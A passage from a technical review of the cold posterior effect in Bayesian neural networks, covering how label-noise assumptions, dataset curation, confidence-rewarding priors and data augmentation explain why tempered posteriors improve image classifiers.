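| Laplace, last layer only | 89.4% | 0.406 |
| Laplace, ignoring correlations | 87.2% | 0.465 |

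The output-preserving posterior avoided the accuracy loss of the Laplace approximation that ignores correlations, but it did not improve on the original network. The loss-preserving version was much worse. The calibration errors in the same comparison are hard to interpret. Miani and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.703 for the original network, with an average confidence of 0.952 and an accuracy of 0.894, but under the usual definition, those two averages mean the error can be at most 0.154.

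The clearest gains were in recognising unfamiliar inputs, measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one. For a network trained on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, the output-preserving posterior raised the AUROC for detecting handwritten digits from 0.714 to 0.861. For a CIFAR-10 network shown photographs of house numbers, the AUROC rose only from 0.874 to 0.881. In a test on celebrity faces, with bald people left out of the training data, the posterior scored 0.81 and an ensemble of separately trained networks scored 0.71.

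On ImageNet, the loss-preserving version of a 28-million-parameter network reduced the calibration error from 0.136 to 0.107, but accuracy fell from 72.6% to 71.6% and the log-loss rose from 1.358 to 1.427.

The guarantee of unchanged training outputs holds only for the linear approximation. In the product network, a step from (1, 1) to (1.3, 0.7) follows the free direction, but the output falls from 1 to 0.91. The method also assumes that the labels contain little noise. With noisy labels, a posterior whose predictions never vary on the training inputs would fit errors in the labels with certainty. Miani and colleagues leave that case unresolved.

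## Labels that are cleaner than the likelihood assumes

Fitting the training labels perfectly helps only if they are correct, as almost all of them are in image benchmarks. A Bayesian classifier that allows for frequent labelling errors will fit these labels too loosely, and cooling will help by tightening the fit. Two papers proposed versions of this explanation in 2020. Adlam and colleagues argued that the prior assumes too much label noise, while Aitchison argued that the likelihood doesn't account for how people select benchmark images.

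### How much label noise a classifier expects

In regression, the modeller sets the noise variance. A softmax classifier has no such parameter, so the label noise it implies depends on the weight prior, which modellers usually choose for convenience.

Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, show how little a single label can do when the prior is vague. Take one training image and $C$ classes, and suppose that every set of class probabilities is equally plausible in advance. Observing the label $y$ multiplies this flat density by $p_y$. The result is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, with density proportional to $\prod_k p_k^{a_k-1}$. Here $a_k$ is 2 for the observed class and 1 for the others. The mean of $p_k$ is $a_k$ divided by the sum of all the $a$'s, so the expected probability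 of the observed label is $2/(C+1)$. Likelihood tempering replaces $p_y$ with $p_y^{1/T}$, as if $1/T$ people had all given the same label, and the expected probability becomes

$$\frac{1+1/T}{C+1/T}.$$

| Classes | Expected probability of the observed label, T = 1 | The same at T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.182 | 0.918 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.505 |

With 100 classes, the model gives a probability of only 2% to a label it has already seen. A real network may be more or less confident, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, because its prior over weights does not make all class probabilities equally plausible. Its prediction for one image also depends on the other training images of the same class.

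Adlam and colleagues measured the expected label noise as the probability that a second label for the same image would differ from the first. For a clear photograph or a legible digit, this probability should be close to zero. With two classes whose scores had independent Gaussian priors, it was 2% at $T=1$, even though a prior variance of 1,000 spread the scores widely. A cold posterior at $T=0.01$ reduced it to about 0.4%. If the labels contain no noise, the probability must be zero, so every function in the posterior has to fit the training labels perfectly. Ensembles of ordinarily trained networks often fit them perfectly, which may help explain why they compete so well with Bayesian neural networks.

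They also found the cold posterior effect in a Gaussian process classifier that corresponds to an infinitely wide network with two hidden layers. With 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images, temperatures below 1 improved both accuracy and log-loss. The sampler used no minibatch gradients, so minibatch noise cannot explain this result.

### An exact case in regression

Gaussian process regression makes the link between temperature and noise exact. Let $K$ contain the prior covariances of the function values at the training inputs, and let $k_*$ contain their covariances with the value at a new input, whose prior variance is $k_{**}$. With noise variance $\sigma^2$, the prediction is Gaussian with mean and variance

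$$\mu=k_*^\top(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad s^2=k_{**}-k_*^\top(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k_*+\sigma^2.$$

Tempering at $T$ multiplies all the prior covariances and the noise variance by $T$. These factors cancel in $\mu$ and leave a single factor of $T$ in $s^2$. Any temperature therefore gives the same predictions as ordinary Bayes with a rescaled prior and noise level. Adlam and colleagues compare tuning $T$ on held-out data to empirical Bayes, which uses the data to help choose a prior.

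In their simulation, overstating the standard deviation of the noise tenfold moved the best temperature below 1, and understating it tenfold moved it above 1. The reason is easy to see if $s^2$ is the same for all test points. With an average squared error of $E$, the average log-loss is

$$\tfrac12\log(2\pi Ts^2)+\frac{E}{2Ts^2},$$

which is smallest at $T=E/s^2$. If the model predicts a variance of 1 but the average squared error is only 0.02, the best temperature is 0.02.

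The comparison with neural-network classifiers is imperfect in two ways. First, cooling leaves $\mu$ unchanged, so it corrects the stated uncertainty without making the predictions more accurate, but in Wenzel and colleagues' experiments it also raised accuracy. Second, Adlam and colleagues also shrink the noise in the new observation, whereas the usual procedure for neural networks tempers only the posterior and predicts with the ordinary likelihood. Adlam and colleagues note that classification has no exact equivalence between changing the temperature and changing the prior.

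### Keeping only the images that people agree on

Aitchison derived a temperature from the way people build benchmarks. The student labellers of CIFAR-10 were told to leave out an image when in doubt, and the data set's creator then checked every label. ImageNet's creators required several crowd workers to agree before including an image.

In Aitchison's simplified model, $S$ people label each image independently, and they guess if the image is ambiguous. The curator keeps the image only if all $S$ labels agree. If the network gives label $y$ a probability of $p$ for a single labeller, the probability that all of them choose $y$ is

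$$p\times p\times\cdots\times p=p^S.$$

If $S$ people label an image independently, the probability that they all choose a given label is the single-labeller likelihood raised to the power $S$, which is equivalent to tempering the likelihood at $T=1/S$. Suppose four people are asked to label a photo as "cat" or "dog", and all choose "cat". One parameter setting gives "cat" a probability of 0.8, and another gives it 0.6. A single label would favour the first setting by a factor of $0.8/0.6 \approx 1.3$, while the four labels together favour it by a factor of $(0.8/0.6)^4 \approx 3.2$.

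| Event | First setting | Second setting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One labeller chooses "cat" | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 |
| All four choose "cat" | 0.4096 | 0.1296 | 3.16 |
| All four choose "dog" | 0.0016 | 0.0256 | 0.06 |
| They disagree and the curator discards the photo | 0.5888 | 0.8448 | 0.70 |
| "Cat", given that all four agree | 0.996 | 0.835 | 1.19 |

A kept photo of a cat favours the more confident setting by a factor of 3.16, compared with 1.33 for a single label. Aitchison argues that the likelihood must cover the photo's presence in the data set as well as its label, which gives $p^S$ times a factor that does not depend on the parameters. The photo is present because people agreed on its label, and their agreement is evidence about the parameters because it suggests that the photo lies far from the boundary between the classes. This is Aitchison's reply to the objection that the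 last row is the right likelihood because the data set contains only photos on which people agreed.

By the same reasoning, each discarded photo is evidence for the less confident setting, because disagreement is more likely when $p$ is near one half. Cold posteriors leave out this evidence. If the curator recorded the discarded photos, the likelihood should include a factor of $1-\sum_y p_y^S$ for each. Otherwise, we have to average this factor over all the photos the curator might have seen, and nobody knows their distribution.

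If 10,000 photos like this one each have a true $p$ of 0.8, the curator keeps, on average, 4,096 labelled "cat" and 16 labelled "dog", and discards 5,888. With all three counts, the maximum-likelihood estimate of $p$ is 0.8. With only the kept photos and the likelihood $p^4$, it is $4096/4112=0.996$, which greatly overstates how often one person would say "cat". But 0.996 is the right probability of "cat" for a test photo that has passed the same filter. Leaving out the discarded photos during training therefore makes up for ignoring the filter at test time.

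Ordinary Bayes would also give 0.996 with so many photos, so the exponent does not affect this estimate. It does change how much weight each photo gets relative to the prior. With a flat prior on $p$, the expected value of $p$ after one kept photo of a cat is 2/3 at $T=1$ and 5/6 at $T=1/4$.

In Aitchison's simulations with Gaussian processes, the best temperature also depended on the test data. When training and testing both used the full curation likelihood, $T=1$ was best. $T=1$ was still roughly the best when he trained on kept points with the single-labeller likelihood but included discarded points in the test. The best temperature fell as $S$ grew, roughly as $1/S$, only when he left the discarded points out of both training and testing. A small Bayesian neural network with 30 hidden units showed the same trend. Its best temperature was 1 for $S=1$, although the results depended on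 the sampler's accuracy.

### Data sets with many labels per image

Under the curation model, tempering should be unnecessary if the likelihood includes every labeller's answer for every image, even the rejected images. No such record exists for CIFAR-10. Aitchison instead used CIFAR-10H, for which about 50 people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. All the labellers agreed on almost half of the images, and no more than two disagreed with the majority on over three-quarters of them.

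Aitchison trained a ResNet-18 on these 10,000 images and tested it on the 50,000 standard training images. Cooling helped a great deal with one label per image, but far less with all 50. However, using 50 labels makes the likelihood about 50 times stronger, which is almost the same as tempering at $T=1/50$. Aitchison acknowledges this and argues that a Bayesian should use all the labels anyway. The experiment shows that a stronger likelihood removes most of the need for cooling, which is also what we would expect under other explanations based on a weak likelihood.

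Galaxy Zoo 2 allows a more direct test. About 50 volunteers classified each galaxy, and the astronomers chose the galaxies by criteria such as brightness, not by how much the volunteers agreed. Aitchison simplified the volunteers' questionnaire to nine classes and made two data sets of 12,500 galaxies each. One was a random sample, and the other contained the galaxies with the most agreement, with the class proportions held fixed. He used 2,500 galaxies from each for training and 10,000 for testing.

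Cooling changed the test error and log-loss by a factor of about three on the high-agreement galaxies, but by only about 20% on the random sample. Both experiments used the same network and the same random rotations of the images, so the choice of galaxies made the difference. However, the high-agreement galaxies are also easier to classify, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the selection process from the effect of clear images and clean labels. The smaller effect in the random sample must have another cause, and Aitchison suggests a misspecified model or errors in the sampler.

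If the single-labeller likelihood is too weak, tempering should also help MAP estimation, which involves no sampling. Aitchison found a very strong effect in MAP estimates for a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation. But the parameters that maximise $\tfrac1T\log p(D\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta)$ also maximise $\log p(D\mid\theta)+T\log p(\theta)$, so for a MAP estimate, strengthening the likelihood is the same as weakening the prior. The result therefore does not show whether the problem lies in the likelihood or the prior.

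### The noisy Dirichlet model

If the trouble is that classifiers expect too much noise, a model that expects clean labels should predict well at $T=1$. Kapoor and colleagues built one by adapting a method for Gaussian process classification. Where tempering adds imaginary labels for the observed class, their noisy Dirichlet model starts with less weight on every class. It multiplies the prior by a Dirichlet density at each training input, with the same parameter $\alpha$ for all classes:

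$$p(\theta\mid D)\;\propto\;p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\prod_{k=1}^{C}p_k(x_i)^{\alpha-1}\Big]\,p_{y_i}(x_i).$$

When $\alpha$ is below 1, the term in brackets is large if some class probabilities are close to zero. This term depends on the training images but not on their labels, so it can count as part of the prior, which leaves the ordinary likelihood. It favours confident predictions on the training images without requiring confidence on every possible input.

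With a flat prior on the class probabilities, the expected probability of the observed label is now $(1+\alpha)/(1+C\alpha)$, the same as for likelihood tempering at $T=\alpha$. With 100 classes and $\alpha=0.01$, it is again 50.5%. The two distributions still differ, because tempering favors confidence only in the observed label, while the Dirichlet term favors confidence in any class.

Sampling from this model was unstable, so Kapoor and colleagues replaced the product of the Dirichlet density and the likelihood with independent Gaussians on the network's output scores. A Dirichlet parameter of $a$ gives a Gaussian with variance $\log(1+1/a)$ and mean $\log a$ minus half that variance. For $\alpha=10^{-6}$, the observed class gets a target score of −0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.83, and every other class gets −20.7 with a standard deviation of 3.7. Training then becomes a regression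 that pushes the observed class's score about 20 units above the others.

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with this model at $\alpha=10^{-6}$. Accuracy was nearly constant across temperatures, and at $T=1$ it was close to the best. With the standard likelihood, accuracy peaked at $T=0.001$. *Appendix for On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* also gives the log-loss, divided here by the number of test images (10,000).

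| Model | Accuracy | Test log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard likelihood, T = 1 | 85.8% | 0.534 |
| Standard likelihood, T = 0.001 | 93.3% | 0.348 |
| Noisy Dirichlet, α = 10⁻⁶ | 92.8% | 0.808 |
| Noisy Dirichlet, α = 0.01 | 91.5% | 0.356 |

At $\alpha=10^{-6}$, the noisy Dirichlet model is nearly as accurate as a cold posterior, but its log-loss is worse than that of ordinary Bayes. At $\alpha=0.01$, it comes close to the cold posterior on both measures. The evidence that the model removes the cold posterior effect is therefore mainly its accuracy, and the best $\alpha$ depends on the measure.

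Kapoor and colleagues also found that data augmentation worsened the fit to the training images across a wide range of temperatures and values of $\alpha$. They saw the same pattern in a small two-class problem sampled with HMC, where the network with the standard likelihood fitted the points reasonably well without augmentation and worse with it. On the augmented data, tempering at $T=0.1$ and a noisy Dirichlet model with $\alpha=10^{-5}$ each produced a nearly perfect fit.

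Renormalising the tempered likelihood, which is the same as dividing the output scores by $T$ before the softmax, does not work as a remedy. On CIFAR-10 it did not remove the effect at any temperature. A coin shows why. Suppose that the probability of heads has a flat prior and the coin lands heads once. Under tempering, the posterior density is proportional to $p^{1/T}$, which concentrates at 1 as $T$ falls. With rescaled scores, it is proportional to

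$$\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T}+(1-p)^{1/T}},$$

which approaches a flat density between 1/2 and 1. The observation then shows only that heads is the more likely side. In a network, dividing the scores by $T$ amounts to rescaling the last layer's weights, and the other weights can partly undo that.

### Priors that reward confidence

In *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, Marek, Paige and Izmailov tested whether changing only the prior could have the same effect as a cold posterior. Widening the Gaussian prior on the weights was not enough. They sampled posteriors of a ResNet-20 for 15 prior widths and 16 temperatures, using CIFAR-10 with augmentation. Networks drawn from the widest priors were very confident before training, but at $T=1$ the posterior had low confidence on the training images at every prior width. Some cold posteriors reached 99% confidence, even though networks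 drawn from their priors were barely more confident than chance.

They also found that the Gaussian approximation in the noisy Dirichlet model changes the likelihood as well as the prior. It is equivalent to combining a valid prior with a likelihood that contains a quadratic term. Neither the prior nor this likelihood alone matched the accuracy of a cold posterior.

The exact Dirichlet term fails because its density has no upper limit. As the bias of one output grows, the probabilities of the other classes approach zero and the density increases forever. On its own, the term therefore has an infinite integral over the weights, and in practice the weights diverged during sampling. A correction for the change of variables from probabilities to weights would be the principled solution, but it is hard to compute because many weight settings give the same probabilities. Marek and colleagues instead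 stop the reward at a minimum log-probability $v$, such as −10 or −50:

$$\log p_{\text{DirClip}}=(\alpha-1)\sum_{k=1}^{C}\max(\log p_k,\,v)+\text{constant}.$$

This is called the DirClip prior, for "clipped Dirichlet". Because it is bounded, multiplying it by a Gaussian prior gives a valid distribution over the weights. At $\alpha=1$ it has no effect, and the ResNet-20 reached 88% training accuracy and 89% test accuracy. With the ordinary likelihood and $T=1$, smaller values of $\alpha$ raised these to 99% and almost 94%, nearly matching a cold posterior.

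Sampling from this posterior is difficult. A sampler that started from random weights worked only for $\alpha$ above 0.8, and below that value accuracy dropped to 10%, the level of guessing. The prior rewards confidence in any class, so it can reinforce a wrong prediction faster than the likelihood corrects it. Suppose that the network is almost certain of a wrong class. For a small gradient step on the output scores, the change in the log-probability of the correct class is proportional to

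$$2-C(1-\alpha).$$

This is positive only if $\alpha$ exceeds $1-2/C$. For ten classes the threshold is 0.8, as in the experiments, and for 100 classes it is 0.98, which leaves little room to strengthen the prior. Marek and colleagues avoided the problem by starting from a network that already classified every training image correctly, but they then needed tiny learning rates and up to 50,000 epochs per sample.

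Individual samples from the DirClip posterior also made extreme mistakes, giving the correct class a log-probability below −10 on almost 10% of test images. Samples from the cold posterior never gave it one that low. Averaging the samples' predictions helps only if at least one sample gives the correct class a reasonable probability. If one of eight samples gives it a probability of 1 and the rest give it nearly 0, the loss is $\log 8$, or about 2.1. If all eight give it $e^{-50}$, the loss is 50. The DirClip posterior needed about 200 samples to reach a log-loss similar to the one a cold posterior reached with about 20.

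Part of the trouble is that the Dirichlet term rewards small probabilities, which is not quite the same as rewarding confidence. With three classes, it can prefer an even split between two of them, with almost nothing on the third, to a 99% prediction for one class. Marek and colleagues therefore proposed a second prior based directly on the largest class probability:

$$p_{\text{conf}}\;\propto\;\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_k p_k(x_i)\Big)^{1/T-1}.$$

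If the network's top prediction for a training image is the correct label, multiplying this prior by the ordinary likelihood gives $p_y^{1/T-1}\,p_y=p_y^{1/T}$, which is exactly the tempered likelihood. The two differ only on misclassified images, and Marek and colleagues prove that the difference disappears as $T$ approaches zero. A very cold posterior therefore approximates an ordinary Bayesian posterior whose prior favors confident predictions on the training inputs.

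This confidence prior is even harder to sample. With two classes and a wrong top choice, the product is $(1-p)^{1/T-1}p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. It peaks at $p=T$. At $T=0.01$ this peak has height 0.0037, compared with 1 at $p=1$, and the density between them falls to about $10^{-30}$ at $p=0.5$. A gradient-based sampler that starts on the wrong side will almost certainly stay there. Up to half of the samples could therefore end up on the wrong side, even though it holds a negligible share of the true posterior. Marek and colleagues conclude that cold posteriors remain the practical choice.

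### Adding wrong labels

If cooling helps because the labels are clean, it should help less when some of them are wrong. Aitchison replaced a growing share of the CIFAR-10 labels with noisy ones, and the benefit of cold posteriors shrank, vanished and then reversed. A small improvement remained at the first temperature below 1, and he suspects this slight cooling compensated for minibatch noise.

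Kapoor and colleagues ran a similar test with a ResNet-18. The table below, from their appendix, gives accuracy and log-loss per test image.

| Label noise | T = 1 | T = 0.1 | T = 0.001 | Noisy Dirichlet, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.8%, 0.53 | 91.8%, 0.36 | 93.3%, 0.35 | 91.5%, 0.36 |
| 10% | 83.1%, 0.64 | 89.7%, 0.43 | 88.5%, 0.59 | 90.3%, 0.40 |
| 20% | 80.6%, 0.78 | 88.5%, 0.54 | 83.0%, 0.83 | 88.7%, 0.45 |
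| 50% | 68.7%, 1.32 | 81.9%, 1.00 | 59.6%, 1.78 | 82.6%, 0.70 |
| 80% | 41.2%, 2.08 | 59.9%, 1.75 | 28.1%, 2.95 | 60.6%, 1.49 |

These results partly support the clean-label explanation. The coldest posteriors do best on clean labels and badly on noisy ones, and the best tested temperature rises from 0.001 to 0.1 when 10% of the labels are noisy. But the best temperature never reaches 1, and even with 80% noise, cooling to $T=0.1$ raises accuracy by almost 19 percentage points. If cooling helped only because the likelihood assumes too many wrong labels, it should no longer help at that noise level.

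The test labels must have stayed clean, since no classifier could predict 82% of labels if half of them were noise. Clean test labels justify more confident predictions than the noisy training labels do, which gives colder posteriors an advantage in log-loss. This does not explain the gain in accuracy. One possible explanation is data augmentation, which can weaken the likelihood regardless of label quality. Kapoor and colleagues tested no temperatures between 0.1 and 1, so the optimum could be somewhat warmer than 0.1.

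The noisy Dirichlet model handles wrong labels best. At 20% noise, its calibration error was 0.024, compared with 0.144 for the best tempered model and 0.179 for ordinary Bayes. However, if $\alpha$ represented the expected label noise, its best value should rise with the noise. The value that gave the best accuracy did rise, from 0.0001 on clean labels to 0.01 at 20% noise and above, but the value that gave the best log-loss stayed at 0.01 from 0% to 50% noise.

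### The same clean labels without the effect

Human curation cannot explain every case. *Priors Matter* (2025) found that lower temperatures also improved Bayesian Q-learning, in which a program learns to play simple video games from its own experience, which no panel of labellers filters. This result counts against Aitchison's mechanism more than against the broader idea of Adlam and colleagues, because the likelihood may still overstate the noise.

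A more troubling problem for both versions is that the effect can disappear while the labels stay just as clean. Izmailov and colleagues used HMC without data augmentation to sample the image and text classifiers from Wenzel and colleagues' study, and found no benefit from cooling. CIFAR-10 was as carefully curated in their experiment as in the original, so clean labels alone are not sufficient to produce the effect.

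Kapoor and colleagues accept this result. They think a Bayesian neural network may represent label noise well enough until augmentation weakens its likelihood, and that augmentation is largely responsible for the published cases. Noci and colleagues, who tested curation separately, found that no single cause explains every case. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but argue that every proposed cause works by changing how much noise the model expects. That claim is hard to test, because almost any benefit from sharpening a classifier's likelihood can be described as a correction for expecting too much noise. Arbel and colleagues interpret the same experiments more cautiously and conclude that modelling the noise correctly reduces the effect but does not completely remove it.

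Cheng and colleagues also left out augmentation and used three clean benchmarks: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Cooling still helped some of their methods much more than others. The labels were the same in every comparison, so the differences must come from how each method approximates the posterior.

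## Data augmentation

Data augmentation means training a classifier on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of each image, all with the original label. It usually improves accuracy, since a mirrored image still shows the same object. It also changes the posterior being sampled, and several researchers attribute most of the cold posterior effect on CIFAR-10 to this change.

### One label spread over many copies

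Suppose that each image $x_i$ has $K$ possible copies $t_1(x_i),\dots,t_K(x_i)$, and that the sampler picks one at random whenever it uses the image. On average, its gradient is then the gradient of the mean log-likelihood over the copies. Apart from the sampler's usual errors, the target distribution is therefore proportional to

$$p(\theta)\,\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Big[p(y_i\mid t_1(x_i),\theta)\times\cdots\times p(y_i\mid t_K(x_i),\theta)\Big]^{1/K},$$

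as *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* shows. Each of the $K$ factors for an image carries an exponent of $1/K$, so the image counts once no matter how many copies it has. But the network now has to fit all $K$ copies, and each copy contributes only $1/K$ of a label's evidence.

How much this softens the likelihood depends on how strongly the network's predictions for the copies are correlated. For example, a two-class problem might have four copies of one image and a flat prior on the probability the network assigns to the correct label for each copy. Without augmentation, observing one label raises the expected probability from 1/2 to 2/3. The table shows the expected probability with augmentation.

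| Treatment of the four copies | Predictions always identical | Predictions unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Average the log-likelihood (usual practice) | 0.667 | 0.556 |
| Count every copy as a separate observation | 0.833 | 0.667 |

If the network always makes the same prediction for all four copies, their factors of $p^{1/4}$ multiply to $p$, and the likelihood is the same as without augmentation. If its predictions for the copies are unrelated, each copy gets a factor of only $p^{1/4}$, so the label has little effect on the prediction. Counting every copy in full fixes this problem but makes the network overconfident when its predictions are identical, because the copies then add no information.

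Moving from the top row to the bottom amounts to likelihood tempering at $T=1/4$. Real networks fall between the two columns because they respond similarly, but not identically, to a frog and its mirror image. The best temperature should therefore lie between $1/K$ and 1.

Augmentation can also increase the benefit of cooling by making training loss a better guide to test loss. Let $G(\theta)$ be the average log-loss of a single network on new data. Under likelihood tempering, the same calculus that gives the slope of the training loss gives

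$$\frac{d}{d(1/T)}\,\mathbb{E}_T[G]=-\mathrm{Cov}_T(G,L).$$

Cooling lowers the average test loss of individual networks sampled from the posterior if networks that fit the training data better also tend to predict better. Zhang shows that augmentation strengthens this effect when the augmented copies carry extra information about how the data arise, which raises the correlation between training and test loss. Zhang also derives similar conditions for the posterior predictive.

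### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on full-size networks

Izmailov and colleagues wanted to measure how well the posterior predicts, with as little approximation error as possible. They used HMC and left out augmentation, because randomly augmented images would have made the posterior density and its gradient random. Their main image classifier was a ResNet-20 without batch normalisation and with a smooth activation function, which made the sampler's proposals more likely to be accepted. They trained it on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images, which divide evenly among their 512 processors, and ran a smaller experiment on CIFAR-100. They also used the CNN-LSTM on IMDB reviews and a small network on five regression data sets.

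HMC needs long trajectories to produce nearly independent samples. Izmailov and colleagues chose a length of $\pi\alpha/2$, where $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the prior. If the posterior equaled the Gaussian prior, this length would make each sample independent of the last. The table shows how many steps of size $10^{-5}$ a trajectory of this length took. Each step required at least one pass through the training data.

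| | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | IMDB, CNN-LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Prior variance | 1/5 | 1/40 |
| Steps per sample | 70,248 | 24,836 |
| Time per sample | about 1 hour | 105 seconds |
| Chains | 3 | 3 |
| Samples kept | 720 | 1,200 |

The CIFAR-10 run took more than 60 million passes through the data, including those used for the discarded first 50 samples of each chain. Training one ordinary network took 500 passes.

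Without augmentation, HMC at $T=1$ reached 89.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.5% for an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks, 86.5% for mean-field variational inference and 83.4% for a single SGD network. HMC also had the best log-loss. These results contradict the impression from Wenzel and colleagues' experiment that the ordinary posterior predicts worse than a single trained network. However, their SGD network reached 92.2% with augmentation and all 50,000 training images, so part of the reversal comes from the weaker SGD baseline in this comparison.

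Izmailov and colleagues varied the temperature of their HMC sampler for the text classifier but not on CIFAR-10. They tested six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, with one chain and 40 samples at each. Accuracy and log-loss were best at $T=1$, while calibration error was slightly lower at colder temperatures.

This result conflicts with Wenzel and colleagues' finding for the same network, but augmentation cannot explain the disagreement because neither team used it on the text data. One difference is the prior variance, which was 1 in the original study and about 1/40 in the HMC runs. Cooling a posterior with a Gaussian prior also narrows the prior, so the narrower prior in the HMC runs already provided part of the effect of cooling. The original result may also depend on details of the sampler. When Izmailov and colleagues ran the original code with its default settings at $T=1$, they got 85.5%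 accuracy and a log-loss of 0.35, compared with the 81% and 0.45 they cite from the original paper.

### Did the chains mix?

Yao had doubted that even HMC would mix on a ResNet. Izmailov and colleagues checked this with a statistic called $\hat R$, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. With three long chains,

$$\hat R\approx1+\frac43\cdot\frac{\text{variance of the chain averages}}{\text{average variance within a chain}},$$

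so a value of 1.1 means that the variance between chain averages is 7.5% of the variance within a chain. They computed $\hat R$ for every class probability on the test set and found values below 1.1 for about 91% of them on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB.

The individual weights mixed less well, and some had very large values of $\hat R$. This does not necessarily harm predictions, because relabelling the hidden units changes the weights without changing the function. On CIFAR-10, however, a single chain and the other two combined predicted the same class for only 94% of test images.

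Comparing chains also cannot reveal regions that all of them miss. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that such regions could in theory contain most of the posterior's probability. The HMC results are good evidence that ordinary Bayesian averaging can predict well on these benchmarks, but they do not prove that the sampler covered the whole posterior.

### Switching augmentation on and off

The direct evidence linking augmentation to the cold posterior effect comes from a separate experiment that used Wenzel and colleagues' stochastic-gradient sampler instead of HMC. Izmailov and colleagues ran a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at two temperatures, with and without augmentation. They also compared batch normalisation with filter response normalisation, which normalises each image separately.

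| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Log-loss, T = 1 | Log-loss, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | no | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | no | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling raised accuracy by about four percentage points with data augmentation, but made both measures worse without it. This pattern held regardless of the type of normalisation, which rules out batch normalisation as the main cause in this setting.

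In the same table, augmentation raised accuracy by only 0.5 to 1.2 points at $T=1$, but by 6 to 9 points at $T=0.1$. This fits the idea that the ordinary augmented posterior gives each copy too little weight for the network to learn much from it.

The experiment used one chain per setting and only two temperatures, so it could have missed a small benefit at an intermediate or colder temperature. Wenzel and colleagues found a small gain in accuracy in their own run without augmentation or batch normalisation. Their accuracy at $T=1$ was almost three points above the corresponding figure in the table, so the two experiments must have differed in other ways. Still, in both experiments the effect was large with augmentation and small or absent without it.

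### Valid likelihoods for augmented images

Besides tending to be soft, the averaged log-likelihood does not correspond to a probability distribution over labels, as Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for one copy of a photo and 0.5 for another. There are three ways to combine the two predictions.

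| Quantity averaged | "Cat" | "Dog" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities (usual practice) | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| Probabilities | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Output scores before the softmax | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

The sum in the first row depends on the weights, because it equals one only when the network gives both copies the same prediction. Averaging either the probabilities or the output scores gives a valid likelihood. In classification, averaging the scores is the same as renormalising the first row.

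Nabarro and colleagues also reject counting every copy as a separate observation. Even a narrow range of rotations produces infinitely many copies of an image, so counting them all would overwhelm the prior. The labels of the copies are not independent either, because a person labelled only the original image.

Random crops and flips produce too many copies to average exactly. Nabarro and colleagues therefore averaged over eight random copies at each step, which on average gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood. The bound tightens as the number of copies grows, and with a single copy it reduces to the usual practice. In a second version, they fixed eight alterations before training and defined the model by those alone, so they could compute the likelihood exactly.

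They tested both versions with a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, using a stochastic-gradient sampler and 300 saved networks per run. Without augmentation there was almost no cold posterior effect. With a valid likelihood the effect remained in three of the four cases:

- Averaging probabilities over random copies still gave a clear benefit from cooling, and the best result overall came from this method at $T=0.001$.
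- Averaging probabilities over eight fixed alterations also left the effect in place, even though the likelihood was exact.
- Averaging output scores over random copies left the effect in place but predicted better at $T=1$ than averaging probabilities did.
- Averaging output scores over eight fixed alterations removed the effect, but this model predicted much worse than the others.

These results refute the claim that the effect arises only because the usual likelihood is invalid. They do not rule out augmentation itself as a cause, because a valid likelihood can favor the observed label just as weakly. In the toy case with four unrelated copies and a flat prior, averaging the probabilities gives an expected probability of 0.542 for the observed label, slightly lower than the 0.556 from the usual method. Both methods spread the evidence from one label over four predictions.

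Nabarro and colleagues instead argue that because augmentation improves predictions so much, a model that includes it is closer to the truth, and we can learn little from the good behaviour of $T=1$ without it. They suggest that data curation or a poor prior causes the remaining effect. Accuracy figures from Izmailov and colleagues' experiment support the first part of this argument. The best result was 91.1% with augmentation and 86.9% without it, so switching augmentation off makes $T=1$ look good mainly by giving up the more accurate classifier.

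### Tempering as a correction for correlated copies

Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann (2022), in *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks*, calculate how much the copies should count. Their simplest example estimates an unknown mean from observations with variance $\sigma^2$. Augmentation makes $B$ copies of each observation by adding independent noise with variance $s^2$. The copies share the error of the original observation, so their average has variance $\sigma^2+s^2/B$. Someone who treats them as independent would calculate $(\sigma^2+s^2)/B$, which is too small. Tempering corrects the mistake exactly if the temperature equals the ratio of the two:

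$$T_B=\frac{\sigma^2+s^2/B}{(\sigma^2+s^2)/B}=\frac{B\sigma^2+s^2}{\sigma^2+s^2}.$$

This temperature is always at least 1, which seems to contradict the cold posterior effect. The difference is only one of bookkeeping. The formula assumes that the likelihood counts all $Bn$ copies, whereas the usual sampler counts $n$ images. On the usual scale, the right temperature is

$$T=\frac{T_B}{B}=\frac{\sigma^2+s^2/B}{\sigma^2+s^2},$$

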